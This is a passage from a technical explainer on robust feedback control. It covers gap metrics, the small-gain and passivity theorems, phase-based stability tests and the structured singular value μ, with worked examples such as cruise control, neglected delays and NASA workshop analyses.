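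The positions of the blocks are assumptions too. In the cruise-control diagram, Δ receives the throttle command and acts on the car's input, and the diagram has no path from the car's speed to the set speed. A driver who keeps adjusting the set speed in response to the car's behavior adds a second feedback path, which the analysis of M and Δ does not cover. The engineer could give the driver a block and a weight, but only after thinking of that connection.

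### When are two models close?

A small Δ should mean that the model is close to the plant, but open-loop behavior is the wrong measure of closeness, as the two earlier pairs of plants from Åström and Murray's chapter *Robust Performance* illustrate. With the output fed straight back (unit feedback), 100/(s + 1) behaves almost exactly like the unstable plant 100/(s − 1). Adding two lags of 0.025 seconds to 100/(s + 1) barely changes its open-loop response but makes the feedback loop unstable.

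JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, from the documentation for a control software library, adds that the plain plant and the one with extra lags would be hard to tell apart using noisy step-test data. A step test mostly reveals slow behaviour, around 1 radian per second, where the lags cause a relative error of only 5%. Unit feedback makes the loop active up to about 100 radians per second, and the error is already 112% at 40 radians per second.

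With 100/(s − 1), the large error is at low frequencies, where it does little harm. For very slow signals, the two plants multiply their input by 100 and −100. Unit feedback turns a response P into P/(1 + P), which is near 1 whenever P is large in magnitude, so the results are 0.99 and 1.01. The H-infinity norm of the difference between the plants is nevertheless larger for the pair that behaves alike in the loop. JuliaControl calculates it as infinity for that pair and 4.84 for the pair that behaves differently.

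The gap metric, which George Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary brought into control theory around 1979, repairs this. It compares the graphs of two plants, a plant's graph being the set of all finite-energy input and output pairs that it allows. If the plants simply multiply by constants a and b, their graphs are straight lines with slopes a and b, and the gap is the sine of the angle between them:

|a − b| / ((1 + a²)(1 + b²))^½

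Lines with slopes 100 and −100 are both almost vertical, so the angle between them is only about one degree and the gap is 0.02. Glenn Vinnicombe's ν-gap applies this formula to the two frequency responses at each frequency and takes the largest value. Differences between the responses count most where their magnitudes are near 1, because unit feedback is most sensitive to them there.

The ν-gap also requires a count of certain unstable zeros to be the same for both plants. If the counts differ, the ν-gap is 1, its maximum. Without this condition, the formula would give 0.2 for the plants 0.1/(s + 1) and 0.1/(s − 1), even though unit feedback of 0.1 is too weak to stabilize the second plant. Their counts differ, so the ν-gap is correctly 1.

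The ν-gap between 100/(s + 1) and the plant with the extra lags is 0.89. (Åström and Murray print 0.98, but their formula gives 0.89, which matches JuliaControl's result.) The ν-gap between 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1) is 0.02, and the older gap metric gives the same value. The older metric is never smaller than the ν-gap, so it is at least 0.89 for the plant with the lags.

These distances are useful because every stable loop has a matching margin. For a plant P and controller C, the margin is the smallest value over all frequencies of

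|1 + PC| / ((1 + |P|²)(1 + |C|²))^½

and C also stabilizes any plant whose ν-gap from P is less than this margin. For 100/(s + 1) under unit feedback it is 0.71. The guarantee therefore covers 100/(s − 1) and not the plant with extra lags. Conversely, as Lanzon and Papageorgiou (2009) point out, the ν-gap comes with a strong necessity result that the gap metric lacks. If the ν-gap between two plants exceeds some achievable margin, at least one controller has a larger margin than that on the first plant and still fails on the second. Vinnicombe recommended keeping the ν-gap below 1/3.

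How close the two plants are still depends on the controller's gain. JuliaControl notes that reducing the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2 stabilizes the plant with the lags, and that the gain could then rise more than fourfold before the loop became unstable. If the factor of 0.2 is counted as part of the plant, the ν-gap between the two plants falls from 0.89 to 0.52. The guarantee now applies because the gap is below the margin, which stays at 0.71.

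### The choice of form

*Robust stability and performance analysis for uncertain linear systems* (Lanzon, Engelken and colleagues, 2011) defines the distance between two plants as the size of the smallest Δ that accounts for their difference. This distance depends on where Δ sits in the diagram. Besides the additive and multiplicative forms, there is a feedback form, P_true = P/(1 + PΔ), in which the unknown block feeds the plant's output back to its input. The table gives unweighted distances from 100/(s + 1). Its last column gives the distance below which unit feedback is guaranteed to stay stable, so each number can be compared only with others in its row.

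| Form of the error | Same plant with two lags | 100/(s − 1) | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4.84 | no stable Δ | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative | 1.15 | no stable Δ | 1.01 |
| Feedback | unbounded | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| ν-gap | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

None of the four forms gives a guarantee for the plant with the lags, which is correct. Only the feedback form and the ν-gap show that 100/(s − 1) is harmless. In feedback form, a constant Δ of −0.02 turns the nominal plant into this one. The multiplicative form excludes 100/(s − 1) altogether, while the feedback form cannot represent even a short neglected lag with a bounded Δ. Lanzon and colleagues extend the additive and multiplicative forms to unstable Δ by adding a separate count of unstable poles. In their example with neglected actuator dynamics, multiplicative distances gave less conservative guarantees than the ν-gap. The ν-gap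 is therefore a sensible default when the engineer knows little about where the error arises, but a more specific form can do better when the source is known.

How much of this an engineer needs in practice is disputed. In *Small World Models* (2026), Recht doubts that the plant with hidden lags is typical and is not convinced that most small robotics demonstrations need sophisticated robust control, though Recht makes an exception for complex aerospace systems. Recht offers this as a judgement, without a survey of cases. Recht advises building models that include the disturbances and signals the system will meet, and measuring the delays and noise between a command and the resulting action. Robotics students told Recht that time spent on such measurements improves performance enormously.

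The calculations above partly support this view. Lags of 0.025 seconds destabilize a loop that would otherwise react in a hundredth of a second, but they would hardly affect a robot that takes half a second to react. The slow robot's engineer still relies on a rough weight, the belief that nothing missing from the model is both slow enough and strong enough to matter.

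## Why does a loop gain below one guarantee stability?

Suppose a loop consists of a known block M, which enlarges signals by a factor of at most γ1, and an unknown block Δ, which enlarges them by at most γ2. One trip around the loop then enlarges a signal by at most γ1γ2. When this product is below one, any signal that enters the loop shrinks on every trip and dies away, so the loop is stable. Zames (1966) turned this idea into a theorem in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. He aimed to derive a loop's stability from properties of its parts, without assuming that the parts are linear or that they behave the same way at all times.

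### The theorem and its proof

The small-gain theorem requires M and Δ each to be stable on their own, with finite gains γ1 and γ2, and it requires γ1γ2 < 1. The loop is then stable. For the proof, let outside signals a and b enter at the two junctions, let x be the signal that goes into M, and let z be the signal that goes into Δ:

x = a + Δ(z)

z = b + M(x)

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the definition of gain gives

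‖x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + γ2‖z‖ and ‖z‖ ≤ ‖b‖ + γ1‖x‖

Substituting the second inequality into the first completes one trip around the loop, and ‖x‖ now appears on both sides:

‖x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + γ2‖b‖ + γ1γ2‖x‖

Collecting the terms in ‖x‖ leaves

‖x‖ ≤ (‖a‖ + γ2‖b‖) / (1 − γ1γ2)

Bounded inputs therefore give a bounded x, and the same argument works for z.

The last step, subtracting γ1γ2‖x‖ from both sides, is valid only if ‖x‖ is finite, which is what the proof was supposed to show. The standard repair is to cut every signal off at some time T. The part of x before T has finite energy even if x later grows without bound, and since neither block's output depends on future inputs, the inequalities hold for the cut-off signals too. The resulting bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for the whole signal. The repair assumes that the loop's equations have a solution for every input, which control theorists call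 well-posedness.

The factor 1/(1 − γ1γ2) is the sum over all trips around the loop, 1 + γ1γ2 + (γ1γ2)² and so on. It is 2 for a loop gain of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, so a loop can pass the test and still amplify disturbances a hundredfold. Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, writes the bound on the gain from a to the output of M as 1/(1/γ1 − γ2). Here 1/γ1 is the test's limit on the gain of Δ and γ2 is the actual gain of Δ, so the bound is one divided by the unused margin.

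In the toy loop from the beginning, where the controller halves the error each second, a constant push of 1 led to an error of 2, so the known part has a gain of 2. Multiplying that by the omitted effects of 0.4 and 0.6 times the error gives loop gains of 0.8 and 1.2, and only the first is below one. If the push and the 0.4 effect act together, the error settles at 10, which equals the bound 2/(1 − 0.8).

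Each block must also be stable on its own. The system 0.5/(s − 1) has a frequency response that never exceeds 0.5, but in a loop with a constant factor of 0.5 its output grows like e^(1.25t), even though the product of the two peaks is only 0.25. The peak of the frequency response equals the gain only for a stable system, and the gain of this one is infinite. For the same reason, M has to be the whole nominal loop, with the controller connected, and not the bare plant. Without its cruise controller, the car is barely stable, and many plants are not stable at all, but a controller that works on the nominal model makes M stable.

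### How large can the unknown part be?

The small-gain theorem holds for a perturbation Δ of any size, provided that the gain of M is small enough to keep the product of the two gains below one. If M has a gain of 0.001, Δ can have a gain of 999. Shukla and Bamieh (2024), in *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems*, warn against inferring from the theorem's name that it applies only to small errors. Perturbation theory in physics, by contrast, usually does require sufficiently small perturbations.

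For the cruise control with k = 0.5, the multiplicative form gave M = −WT, where T = 0.66/(s + 0.67). The loop is stable for every plant in the set if |W(iω)| × |T(iω)| stays below 1 at every frequency, so the tolerable relative error at each frequency is just under 1/|T|. This limit is about 102% for very slow changes and about 1500% at 10 radians per second, where the controller hardly acts on the speed and little of the error feeds back. Raising k to 5 cuts the tolerable error at 10 radians per second to about 180%.

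NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, gives an example of how this limits a design. The plant is 5/(s + 2), and the weight allows an error of 10% for slow signals, rising to 100% near 20 radians per second and about 1000% near 200. A controller that is active up to 6 radians per second gives ‖WT‖∞ = 0.3, so the guarantee would hold for errors up to 3.3 times the size the weight allows. A faster controller, active up to 30 radians per second, gives 1.42, which exceeds one, so the guarantee does not apply. Both controllers look comfortable by the classical measure, with phase margins of 91 and 76 degrees.

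### Why a failed test means real danger

For a linear M and a completely unknown Δ, the theorem's condition is no stricter than necessary. Whenever the gain of M is 1 or more, some Δ of gain at most 1 makes the loop unstable, and there is a recipe for finding it. An engineer therefore has no guarantee that the faster controller would work.

With one signal in each direction, let ω₀ be the frequency at which |M(iω)| peaks, and choose a Δ whose response there is 1/M(iω₀). A sinusoid at ω₀ then returns from each trip around the loop with the same size and timing, so it never dies out. Shukla and Bamieh build such a Δ from a constant factor of 1/‖M‖∞ and a delay just long enough to bring the sinusoid back in step. They remark that delays, or blocks that act like delays, are typically what destabilizes linear loops. For the faster controller, NASA constructs a first-order Δ of gain 0.70 that makes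 the loop oscillate at 199 radians per second. The lecture suggests trying this Δ in a detailed nonlinear simulation, since a failed test gives a specific bad case to study.

With several signals, M is a matrix at each frequency. Its largest singular value σ is the most by which it can stretch any combination of inputs. Let v be the combination that it stretches most and u the resulting output, both scaled to length 1, so that Mv = σu. The dangerous block is

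Δ = (1/σ) v u*

where u* is the conjugate transpose of u. This Δ turns u into v/σ and blocks everything perpendicular to u. M then turns v/σ back into u, and the signal has survived the trip intact. The gain of Δ is 1/σ, which is at most 1 if σ is at least 1. The remaining task is to find a stable system that has this response at ω₀. MIT OpenCourseWare does it with factors of the form (s − α)/(s + α), which shift the phase of a signal and leave its size alone at every frequency, so the gain of Δ stays at 1/σ.

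NASA applies the test to Doyle's simplified model of a spinning satellite with two control channels. The model has ‖T‖∞ = 10.05, so the margin is 0.0995. At frequency zero, T is the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (−10, 1). With u = (1, 0), the recipe gives an error that reduces the first command by 1% and subtracts 10% of the first command from the second. This small coupling between the channels is enough to bring the satellite to the edge of instability.

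The number 1/‖M‖∞ is therefore the exact stability margin against a block when the engineer knows only its size. Once the engineer knows more, the test becomes conservative. Besides a Δ made of several separate blocks, MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an error whose phase is known to within 30 degrees either way. Suppose the cruise control's relative error is of this kind. T lags by at most 90 degrees, so a signal that passes through both T and the error ends up between 120 degrees late and 30 degrees early. Sustaining an oscillation takes a shift of 180 degrees, so the loop is stable however large the error is. The small-gain test ignores phase, so for slow changes it guarantees stability only for errors below 102%. In the toy loop, the test is conservative because it ignores sign. An omitted effect of −0.6 times the error also gives a loop gain of 1.2, but it helps the controller,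 and the error shrinks tenfold every second.

Zames's proof allows Δ to be nonlinear or to change over time. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2018) proves that the condition is also necessary for certain known systems. The known block must be linear, and it may vary over time only through invertible linear factors of gain 1 placed before and after a time-invariant core. For one gain bound to hold for the loop with every nonlinear block of gain up to α, the known block's gain must be below 1/α. For a time-invariant M, the limit on Δ's gain is 1/‖M‖∞ whether Δ is linear or nonlinear, so an engineer who allows for nonlinear errors of the same gain gives up no margin. The converse doesn't extend to every nonlinear known system, where gains can depend on the size of the signal.

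### A neglected delay

A neglected delay is a good case for checking how conservative the test is in practice, because the true stability limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the plant is an integrator, 1/s, under proportional control with gain k, and the engineer has neglected a delay of θ seconds. The nominal model is stable for every positive k. In the real loop, the integrator delays a sinusoid of frequency ω by a quarter of a cycle, and the neglected delay adds another quarter when ωθ = π/2. The loop multiplies the sinusoid's size by k/ω, which equals 1 at ω = k. The loop reaches its stability limit when both conditions hold, at kθ = π/2, or about 1.57, and it is stable for any smaller positive kθ.

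For the small-gain test, the nominal loop has T = k/(s + k), and the relative error from the delay is e^(−iωθ) − 1. A crude bound on the size of that error is ωθ. The test then requires

ωθ × k/(ω² + k²)^½ < 1 at every frequency

The left side rises with frequency towards kθ, so the test certifies every kθ below 1.

The exact size of the error is 2|sin(ωθ/2)|. With x = ωθ, the test becomes

(kθ)² < x²/(1 − 2 cos x) wherever 1 − 2 cos x is positive

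The right side has a minimum of about 2.18 near x = 1.99, so the test certifies kθ up to about 1.48. The table also includes the earlier weight for a delay, 2.2θs/(θs + 1), which is in a form that design software can handle.

| Bound on the error | Largest kθ certified | Share of the true limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2θs/(θs + 1) | 0.83 | 53% |
| ωθ | 1.00 | 64% |
| 2\|sin(ωθ/2)\| | 1.48 | 94% |
| None (true limit) | 1.57 | 100% |

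For the cruise control with k = 0.5, which behaves almost like an integrator, the last three rows correspond to delays of 1.5, 2.2 and 2.4 seconds.

Most of the loss comes from overstating the size of the error. A delay can never cause an error of more than 200%, but the bound ωθ keeps growing with frequency. The crude test reaches its limit at extremely high frequencies, where the bound overstates the error most. The simple weight loses even more because it is more than twice the real error at low frequencies. A better weight recovers everything lost by overstating the error.

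The last 6% comes from ignoring phase. At x = 1.99 the set contains a plant that lags the model by 90 degrees and responds 35% more strongly, and this plant would make the loop oscillate at kθ = 1.48. The real delay causes an error of the same size at that frequency, but the error's phase is about 20 degrees away from the one that would cause oscillation, because a delay never makes a signal stronger.

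### Tests that keep the phase

Ignoring phase makes the small-gain test only slightly conservative in the delay example, but it can make the test far more conservative in other cases. Consider a robot arm with mass m and damping d pressing against a springy object, a mass and spring of the kind Khong and van der Schaft use to explain passivity. The arm turns force into velocity with a gain of 1/d. The velocity compresses the object, which pushes back with a force. If the object has stiffness κ and slowly relaxes at a rate r, its gain from velocity to force is κ/r. With d = 1, κ = 100 and r = 1, the loop gain is 100, and for a perfect spring that never relaxes it is infinite. Yet the loop is stable for every stiffness, because its characteristic equation, (ms + d)(s + r) + κ = 0, has only positive coefficients.

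The arm is safe because the object cannot give back more energy than the arm has put into it. Force times velocity is power, so the energy put into the object is the integral over time of its input times its output. For a system with input u and output y, let ⟨u, y⟩ denote this integral. The system is passive if ⟨u, y⟩ ≥ 0 for every input and every stopping time. It is output strictly passive if ⟨u, y⟩ ≥ ε‖y‖² for some ε > 0. The arm satisfies this with ε = d because its damping always dissipates energy.

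The passivity theorem also has a short proof. Let the arm, with velocity y₁, feel an outside force e minus the object's force y₂. Then

⟨e, y₁⟩ = ⟨e − y₂, y₁⟩ + ⟨y₂, y₁⟩ ≥ ε‖y₁‖² + 0

The first term on the right belongs to the arm and the second to the object. Since ⟨e, y₁⟩ is at most ‖e‖‖y₁‖, we get ‖y₁‖ ≤ ‖e‖/ε. The derivation uses no bound on the object's gain. Zames's 1966 paper already included conditions of this type, under the name "positivity".

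Khong and van der Schaft also prove a converse here. If a robot must be stable in contact with every passive environment, with one gain bound that holds for all of them, then it must be output strictly passive at the point of contact. Their proof covers robots whose behaviour is the sum of a linear time-invariant part and a linear passive part. For these robots, a designer who knows only that the environment is passive can guarantee this stability only by making the robot output strictly passive.

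Passivity is a strong assumption, though. An object with its own power source need not be passive, and a delay is not passive. A linear passive system with one input and one output shifts the phase of every sinusoid by at most 90 degrees, while a delay of θ seconds shifts it by more than that at angular frequencies above π/(2θ).

Small-phase theorems relax the requirement. In the version in *When Small Gain Meets Small Phase* (Zhao, Chen and Qiu, 2022), the phases of the two systems only have to add up to less than 180 degrees at each frequency, so one can exceed 90 degrees if the other is far enough below it. With several signals, the phases come from the numerical range of the matrix A, which is the set of numbers x*Ax for all vectors x of length 1. If this set does not contain zero, it lies in a sector of the complex plane, and the sector's edges give the largest and smallest phases.

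Zhao and colleagues also combine the two kinds of test in a theorem that applies the phase test below a chosen cut-off frequency and the gain test above it. This suits a typical mechanical system, which has a large gain at low frequencies and a large phase shift at high ones, so neither test works across the whole range. The same division gives the true limit of 1.57 in the delay example. Below ω = k, the total lag is 90 degrees plus that of the delay, which stays under 180 degrees as long as kθ < π/2. Above ω = k, the loop gain k/ω is less than 1. The theorem as stated covers only ratios of polynomials, which excludes delays, but for a single loop the classical Nyquist criterion justifies the same reasoning. This calculation relies on knowing that the missing part is a delay. If the engineer has only a bound on the size of the error, there is no phase to add up.

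Another result, called the small vase theorem after the shape of a region in its diagram, covers the case where the unknown block satisfies a bound on its gain or a bound on its phase, but the engineer doesn't know which. The known block then has to pass both the gain test and the phase test.

Phase has a further disadvantage in larger systems. As Ponomarev explains, one can multiply the gains of any number of blocks in a row, but can't add the phases of matrices in the same way beyond two blocks. Suppose three devices each handle a pair of signals, pictured as an arrow in a plane. Each device passes the part of the arrow along one direction and almost nothing perpendicular to it, and the three directions are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Each device has a phase of zero, but an arrow at 120 degrees comes out of the chain reversed, at about an eighth of its length. Adding the phases would give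 zero and suggest that the loop would be stable at any amplification, yet amplifying eightfold and closing the loop with a minus sign would bring it to the edge of instability. Ponomarev instead tracks six quantities for each block rather than one, which works best when each block treats all its signals nearly alike.

Much recent work uses the scaled relative graph, which records gain and angle together and also applies to nonlinear systems. *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Khong and Sepulchre, 2026) defines it by comparing the difference between two inputs with the difference between their outputs. The ratio of the norms of these differences gives a distance from the origin, and their inner product gives an angle, as it does for two arrows. Each pair of inputs gives a point in the complex plane and its mirror image, and all pairs together give a region.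 Under some technical conditions, the loop is stable if one system's region stays clear of the other's inverted region, which is found by swapping input and output.

The regions in the two older theorems have simple shapes. A system with gain γ1 has a region inside a circle of radius γ1. The inverted region of the other system lies outside a circle of radius 1/γ2, so there is a gap between the two regions when γ1γ2 < 1. For passive systems, the regions lie on opposite sides of the vertical axis once the minus sign of the feedback is included. An engineer who knows something about both gain and angle can draw a tighter region than either theorem uses.

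Tests based on such regions are known to be exact only in some cases. *Symmetry Is Almost All You Need* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies unknown blocks with a bounded gain, a bounded angle or both. It proves that the corresponding test is necessary as well as sufficient at a single frequency, where the blocks are matrices. For example, if the unknown block's angle can be up to 30 degrees either way, the known block's angle must be below 150 degrees. The result extends to any region that is symmetric about a suitable axis, but it generally fails for lopsided ones. For whole systems, where a single stable Δ has to satisfy the condition at all frequencies, only the gain test is known to be necessary. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the other tests are too.

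The region can also describe systems with infinite gain, such as an integrator, whose region is the vertical axis without the origin. Earlier versions of the theorem required both systems to be stable, because their proofs scale one system down to zero and then gradually restore it. That doesn't work for an integrator, since even a tiny fraction of one has infinite gain. Chen and colleagues replace the scaling with a different path. In their example, a capacitor (an integrator) and a nonlinear resistor form a loop with a stable linear system that dissipates energy. They start from a leaky capacitor, 1/(s + 1), and reduce the leak to zero while checking that the two regions stay apart throughout. The most practical form of their theorem requires the other system in the loop to be linear and stable, and finding a suitable path still takes some guesswork.

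## What does the structured singular value add?

When the errors have several sources, Δ consists of separate blocks with zeros between them, and the small-gain test ignores those zeros. The structured singular value, μ, is a measure of the known block M that accounts for them. For a linear loop, it gives the exact size of error that the loop can tolerate. But μ is hard to compute, and the reliability of the result depends on how well the engineer has judged which errors can occur and where.

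### The definition

In the loop of M and Δ, the signals satisfy p = Mq and q = Δp, so (I − MΔ)p = 0. If the matrix I − MΔ is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero, a signal can circulate forever without any outside input. The definition of μ looks for the smallest error that allows this:

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ of the allowed structure that makes I − MΔ singular)

The size of Δ is its largest singular value. If no Δ of the allowed structure makes the matrix singular, μ is zero. In *Bounded Real Lemma and Structured Singular Value Versus Diagonal Scaling*, Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2014) credit John Doyle and Michael Safonov with introducing μ independently.

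For a dynamic system, M is a different matrix at each frequency, so the engineer calculates μ at each one. If M is stable and Δ grows gradually from zero, the loop can become unstable only by first sustaining an oscillation at some frequency. So the loop is stable for every Δ with the given structure and gain at most 1 if and only if the peak of μ over all frequencies is below 1. If the peak is 0.5, the loop stays stable even for errors almost twice that size.

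Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, show that two familiar quantities are special cases. If every channel has the same unknown factor δ, then μ is the spectral radius ρ(M), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of M. If Δ can be any matrix at all, μ is the largest singular value σ(M), and the test is the small-gain test again. Every other structure allows more errors than the first case and fewer than the second, so

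ρ(M) ≤ μ(M) ≤ σ(M)

The structured singular value lies between the spectral radius and the largest singular value, which can be far apart. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are both ½ and whose largest singular value is about 250. The loop tolerates an error of size up to 2 if the error is the same in all channels, but only up to 0.004 if the error can be any matrix.

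### Two small examples

Suppose Δ consists of two independent errors, δ1 and δ2, and M is the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0.001, 0). A signal passes through both errors on each trip around the loop, which multiplies it by 10 × δ2 × 0.001 × δ1. The determinant of I − MΔ is therefore 1 − 0.01δ1δ2. This is zero only if δ1δ2 = 100, so at least one error must have a size of 10 or more. Hence μ = 0.1, and the system is stable for all errors smaller than 10. But the largest singular value of M is 10, so the small-gain test guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. The test also covers errors that connect the first channel directly to the second. A connection of strength 0.1 would create a loop that includes only the factor of 10, with a gain of 1. If the engineer is sure that no such connection exists, ignoring the structure understates the margin by a factor of 100.

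The second matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It adds the two error signals and sends the sum to δ1 and its negative to δ2. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the sum by δ1 − δ2, and the determinant is 1 − δ1 + δ2. Equal errors in both channels cancel at any size. One error alone can destabilize the loop at size 1, and two errors of opposite sign can do so at 0.5 each.

| Errors that can occur | Limit for the first matrix | Limit for the second matrix |
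|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two at a time | none | 1 |
| The same error in both channels | 10 | none |
| Independent errors in both | 10 | 0.5 |
| Any error, including cross-coupling | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For the second matrix, μ is 2, the same as the largest singular value, so the small-gain test gives the exact margin. Assuming too much structure is dangerous here. An engineer who tested one channel at a time would overestimate the margin by a factor of two, and one who assumed that the errors in both channels were always equal would find no limit on the error the system could tolerate. Recht gives the example of an espresso machine with separate controllers for water temperature and pressure. Each loop may have a good margin by itself, but these margins can be misleading because the loops affect each other.

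### A bound from above

The definition requires a search over all possible Δ, which is rarely practical, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds on μ instead. The upper bound comes from a change of units. If an engineer multiplies both signals of the first channel by a factor d, then M becomes DMD⁻¹, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries d and 1. Each error δ stays the same, because its input and output change by the same factor. Stability does not depend on the units, so μ stays the same too. The largest singular value changes, but it is an upper bound on μ in any units.

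The two nonzero entries of the first matrix become 10d and 0.001/d. With d = 0.01, both equal 0.1, and the largest singular value falls from 10 to 0.1. This proves that errors below 10 are safe, without any search over δ1 and δ2. For the second matrix, the largest singular value after scaling is d + 1/d, which is never below 2, so no change of units helps.

When an otherwise unknown block handles several signals, D must scale them all by the same factor. If a single unknown number appears in several places, D can also mix the signals belonging to that number. Finding the best D is a convex problem, so software can approximate the true minimum as closely as needed without getting stuck at a false one. To check whether the bound can go below β, software looks for a positive definite matrix X = D² such that M*XM − β²X is negative definite. Such an X is a certificate that anyone can check without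 repeating the search.

### A bound from below

Any particular Δ that makes I − MΔ singular gives a lower bound on μ, and it also shows the engineer a specific case that fails. Packard and Doyle describe a power iteration for finding one. It starts with two trial vectors b and w of length 1. For a Δ made of separate, otherwise unknown blocks, each round has four steps:

1. Multiply b by M and scale the result to length 1. Call it a.
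2. Give each block of a the length of the corresponding block of w, keeping its direction. Call the result z.
3. Multiply z by the conjugate transpose of M and scale the result to length 1. This is the new w.
4. Give each block of w the length of the corresponding block of a. This is the new b.

If the vectors converge, the scaling factors in steps 1 and 3 become equal, and their common value β is a lower bound on μ. The dangerous Δ is the one that maps βa to b. For the second matrix, starting from b = (0.8, 0.6) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the factor is 1.98 in the first round and 2 in the second. The final vectors a and b are proportional to (1, −1) and (1, 1), so Δ has δ1 = 0.5 and δ2 = −0.5, the combination found above.

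The iteration can also fail. For the first matrix, if all the entries of b and w start out equal, the factor alternates forever between 7.07 and 0.0014 instead of reaching the correct 0.1. Packard and Doyle list such cycles among the method's problems, along with convergence to values that are too low, but they report that it works well in practice and that universities and industry use it extensively. In benchmarks by ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, a version of it was the most efficient method when some or all of the errors are complex, giving very accurate results in little computing time.

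### When the two bounds meet

Let s be the number of unknown scalars that may appear in several places, and f the number of full blocks, in which every entry is unknown. Ball and colleagues state that the best scaled upper bound equals μ for every matrix M if and only if 2s + f ≤ 3. With no such scalars, the bound is therefore exact for up to three full blocks. Raymond Redheffer proved the case of two full blocks in 1959, before μ was named.

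With four blocks, the upper bound can exceed μ. Packard and Doyle give an example with four independent scalar errors where the upper bound is 1 and an extensive numerical search puts μ at about 0.873. The upper bound therefore guarantees stability only for errors below 1, although the true limit is about 1.15. In an example with one repeated scalar error and two single ones, the upper bound can get arbitrarily close to 2.41 while μ is 1. Ball and colleagues add that there is no general limit on the size of the gap.

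The bounds have worked better in practice than these results suggest. Before theorists had proved much about them, engineers at Honeywell, in particular Joe Wall, routinely computed the upper and lower bounds on μ and usually found them within a few percent of each other. In 1993 Packard and Doyle knew of no problem with a large gap when all the errors were complex and none was repeated. Engineers don't have to rely on this experience, because they can compute both bounds for their own system and see the gap. If the bounds are far apart, the true margin is uncertain, but the upper bound still gives a valid guarantee.

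### A performance requirement becomes one more block

A stable loop can still be useless if disturbances throw it far off course. Suppose the plant is P(1 + W1Δ), as in the multiplicative error model, and K is the controller. Write S = 1/(1 + PK) and T = PK/(1 + PK). In the nominal model, feedback multiplies a disturbance at the output by S. With the error included, the factor is

S / (1 + W1TΔ)

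and the worst Δ makes its magnitude |S|/(1 − |W1T|). If the engineer requires this magnitude to stay below 1/|W2| at each frequency, for some weight W2, the condition becomes

|W1T| + |W2S| < 1 at every frequency

Stability alone requires |W1T| to be below 1, and performance with a perfect model requires |W2S| to be below 1. A system can meet both conditions and still miss its performance target when the model is imperfect. If both terms are 0.9 at the same frequency, the worst disturbance response is nine times the permitted one.

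At 0.1 radians per second, the cruise control with k = 0.5 has |S| = 0.15 and |T| = 0.97, so the nominal loop reduces a disturbance at that frequency to 15% of its size. With a model error of up to 20%, the worst case is 0.148/(1 − 0.195), or 18%.

MIT OpenCourseWare derives the same condition from μ by adding a second, fictitious block that feeds the output error back to the point where the disturbance enters. By the small-gain theorem and its converse, the loop stays stable for every such block of gain at most 1 exactly when the gain from disturbance to error is below 1. This turns the performance question into a stability question with two independent blocks. Here M is a column a times a row b, and μ of such a matrix is |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂|, which in this case equals |W1T| + |W2S|. The same formula gives 2 for the second matrix above, which is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, 1). Systems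 with more errors usually have no such formula, but the engineer can still add the performance block and compute the bounds as before.

### Three analyses from a NASA workshop

The first example in NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) is a plant with two inputs and two outputs. Each output is the integral of its own input, and the first output also includes ten times the integral of the second input. The controller feeds each output back to its own input. Tested one at a time, both loops have a phase margin of 90 degrees and tolerate any increase in gain. But when Δ can be any matrix, the margin is only 0.196.

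A short calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction ε of the first command leaks into the second input. The characteristic equation of the loop is then

s² + (2 + 10ε)s + 1 = 0

At ε = −0.2 the middle term vanishes and the loop oscillates forever. The plant amplifies signals tenfold from the second channel to the first, and the leak carries them back. Without the leak, no loop runs through both channels, and independent errors in the two channels are harmless up to a size of 1, about five times the unstructured margin. NASA measures the structured margin on a different scale and gets about 2.0, nearly the same as for each loop separately. An engineer has to find out whether the leak is physically possible before choosing between the structured and unstructured margins.

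NASA's second example is closer to a flexible aircraft or spacecraft. The plant has a vibration at 13 radians per second with very little damping. One controller weakens all fast signals. The other is about twice as fast and has a notch filter, which cancels the vibration by removing a narrow band of frequencies around it. The vibration's frequency and damping are uncertain by 20%.

| | Controller that weakens fast signals | Controller with a notch |
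|---|---|---|
| Phase margin | 55 degrees | 65 degrees |
| Tolerable increase in gain | 5.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Tolerable error in frequency and damping | 63% | 3.7% |

The notch controller has the better phase margin and an acceptable gain margin, but it fails if the vibration is at 12.5 radians per second instead of 13 and has slightly less damping than expected, because the notch then misses the vibration. The classical margins don't show this because they vary the gain and delay of the whole loop while keeping the vibration's frequency and damping at their modeled values.

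The third example combines several kinds of error in a plant with two inputs. The plant's natural frequency is uncertain by 10%, and each input has unmodeled dynamics that rise from 10% or 20% for slow signals to more than 100% for fast ones. The bounds on the stability margin are 2.213 and 2.217, so the loop would stay stable with more than twice the expected errors. Performance suffers much earlier, since the analysis with a performance block added shows that the peak gain from the reference to the tracking error can rise from 1.13 to 2.16 with errors of the expected size.

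### Designing a controller with μ

So far, μ has only measured the margin of a given controller. To design one, an engineer would ideally choose the controller K that minimizes the peak of μ. Since μ is hard to compute, the usual method minimizes its scaled upper bound instead. In *Robust Multivariable Control*, Helmersson writes this bound as the H-infinity norm of DM(K)D⁻¹, where M depends on K and D leaves the performance channel unscaled.

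D–K iteration alternates between optimizing D and K. With D fixed, finding the best K is an ordinary H-infinity design problem, which standard software solves. With K fixed, the software finds the best D at each of many frequencies and fits a stable transfer function to the results. The engineer repeats the two steps until the bound stops falling.

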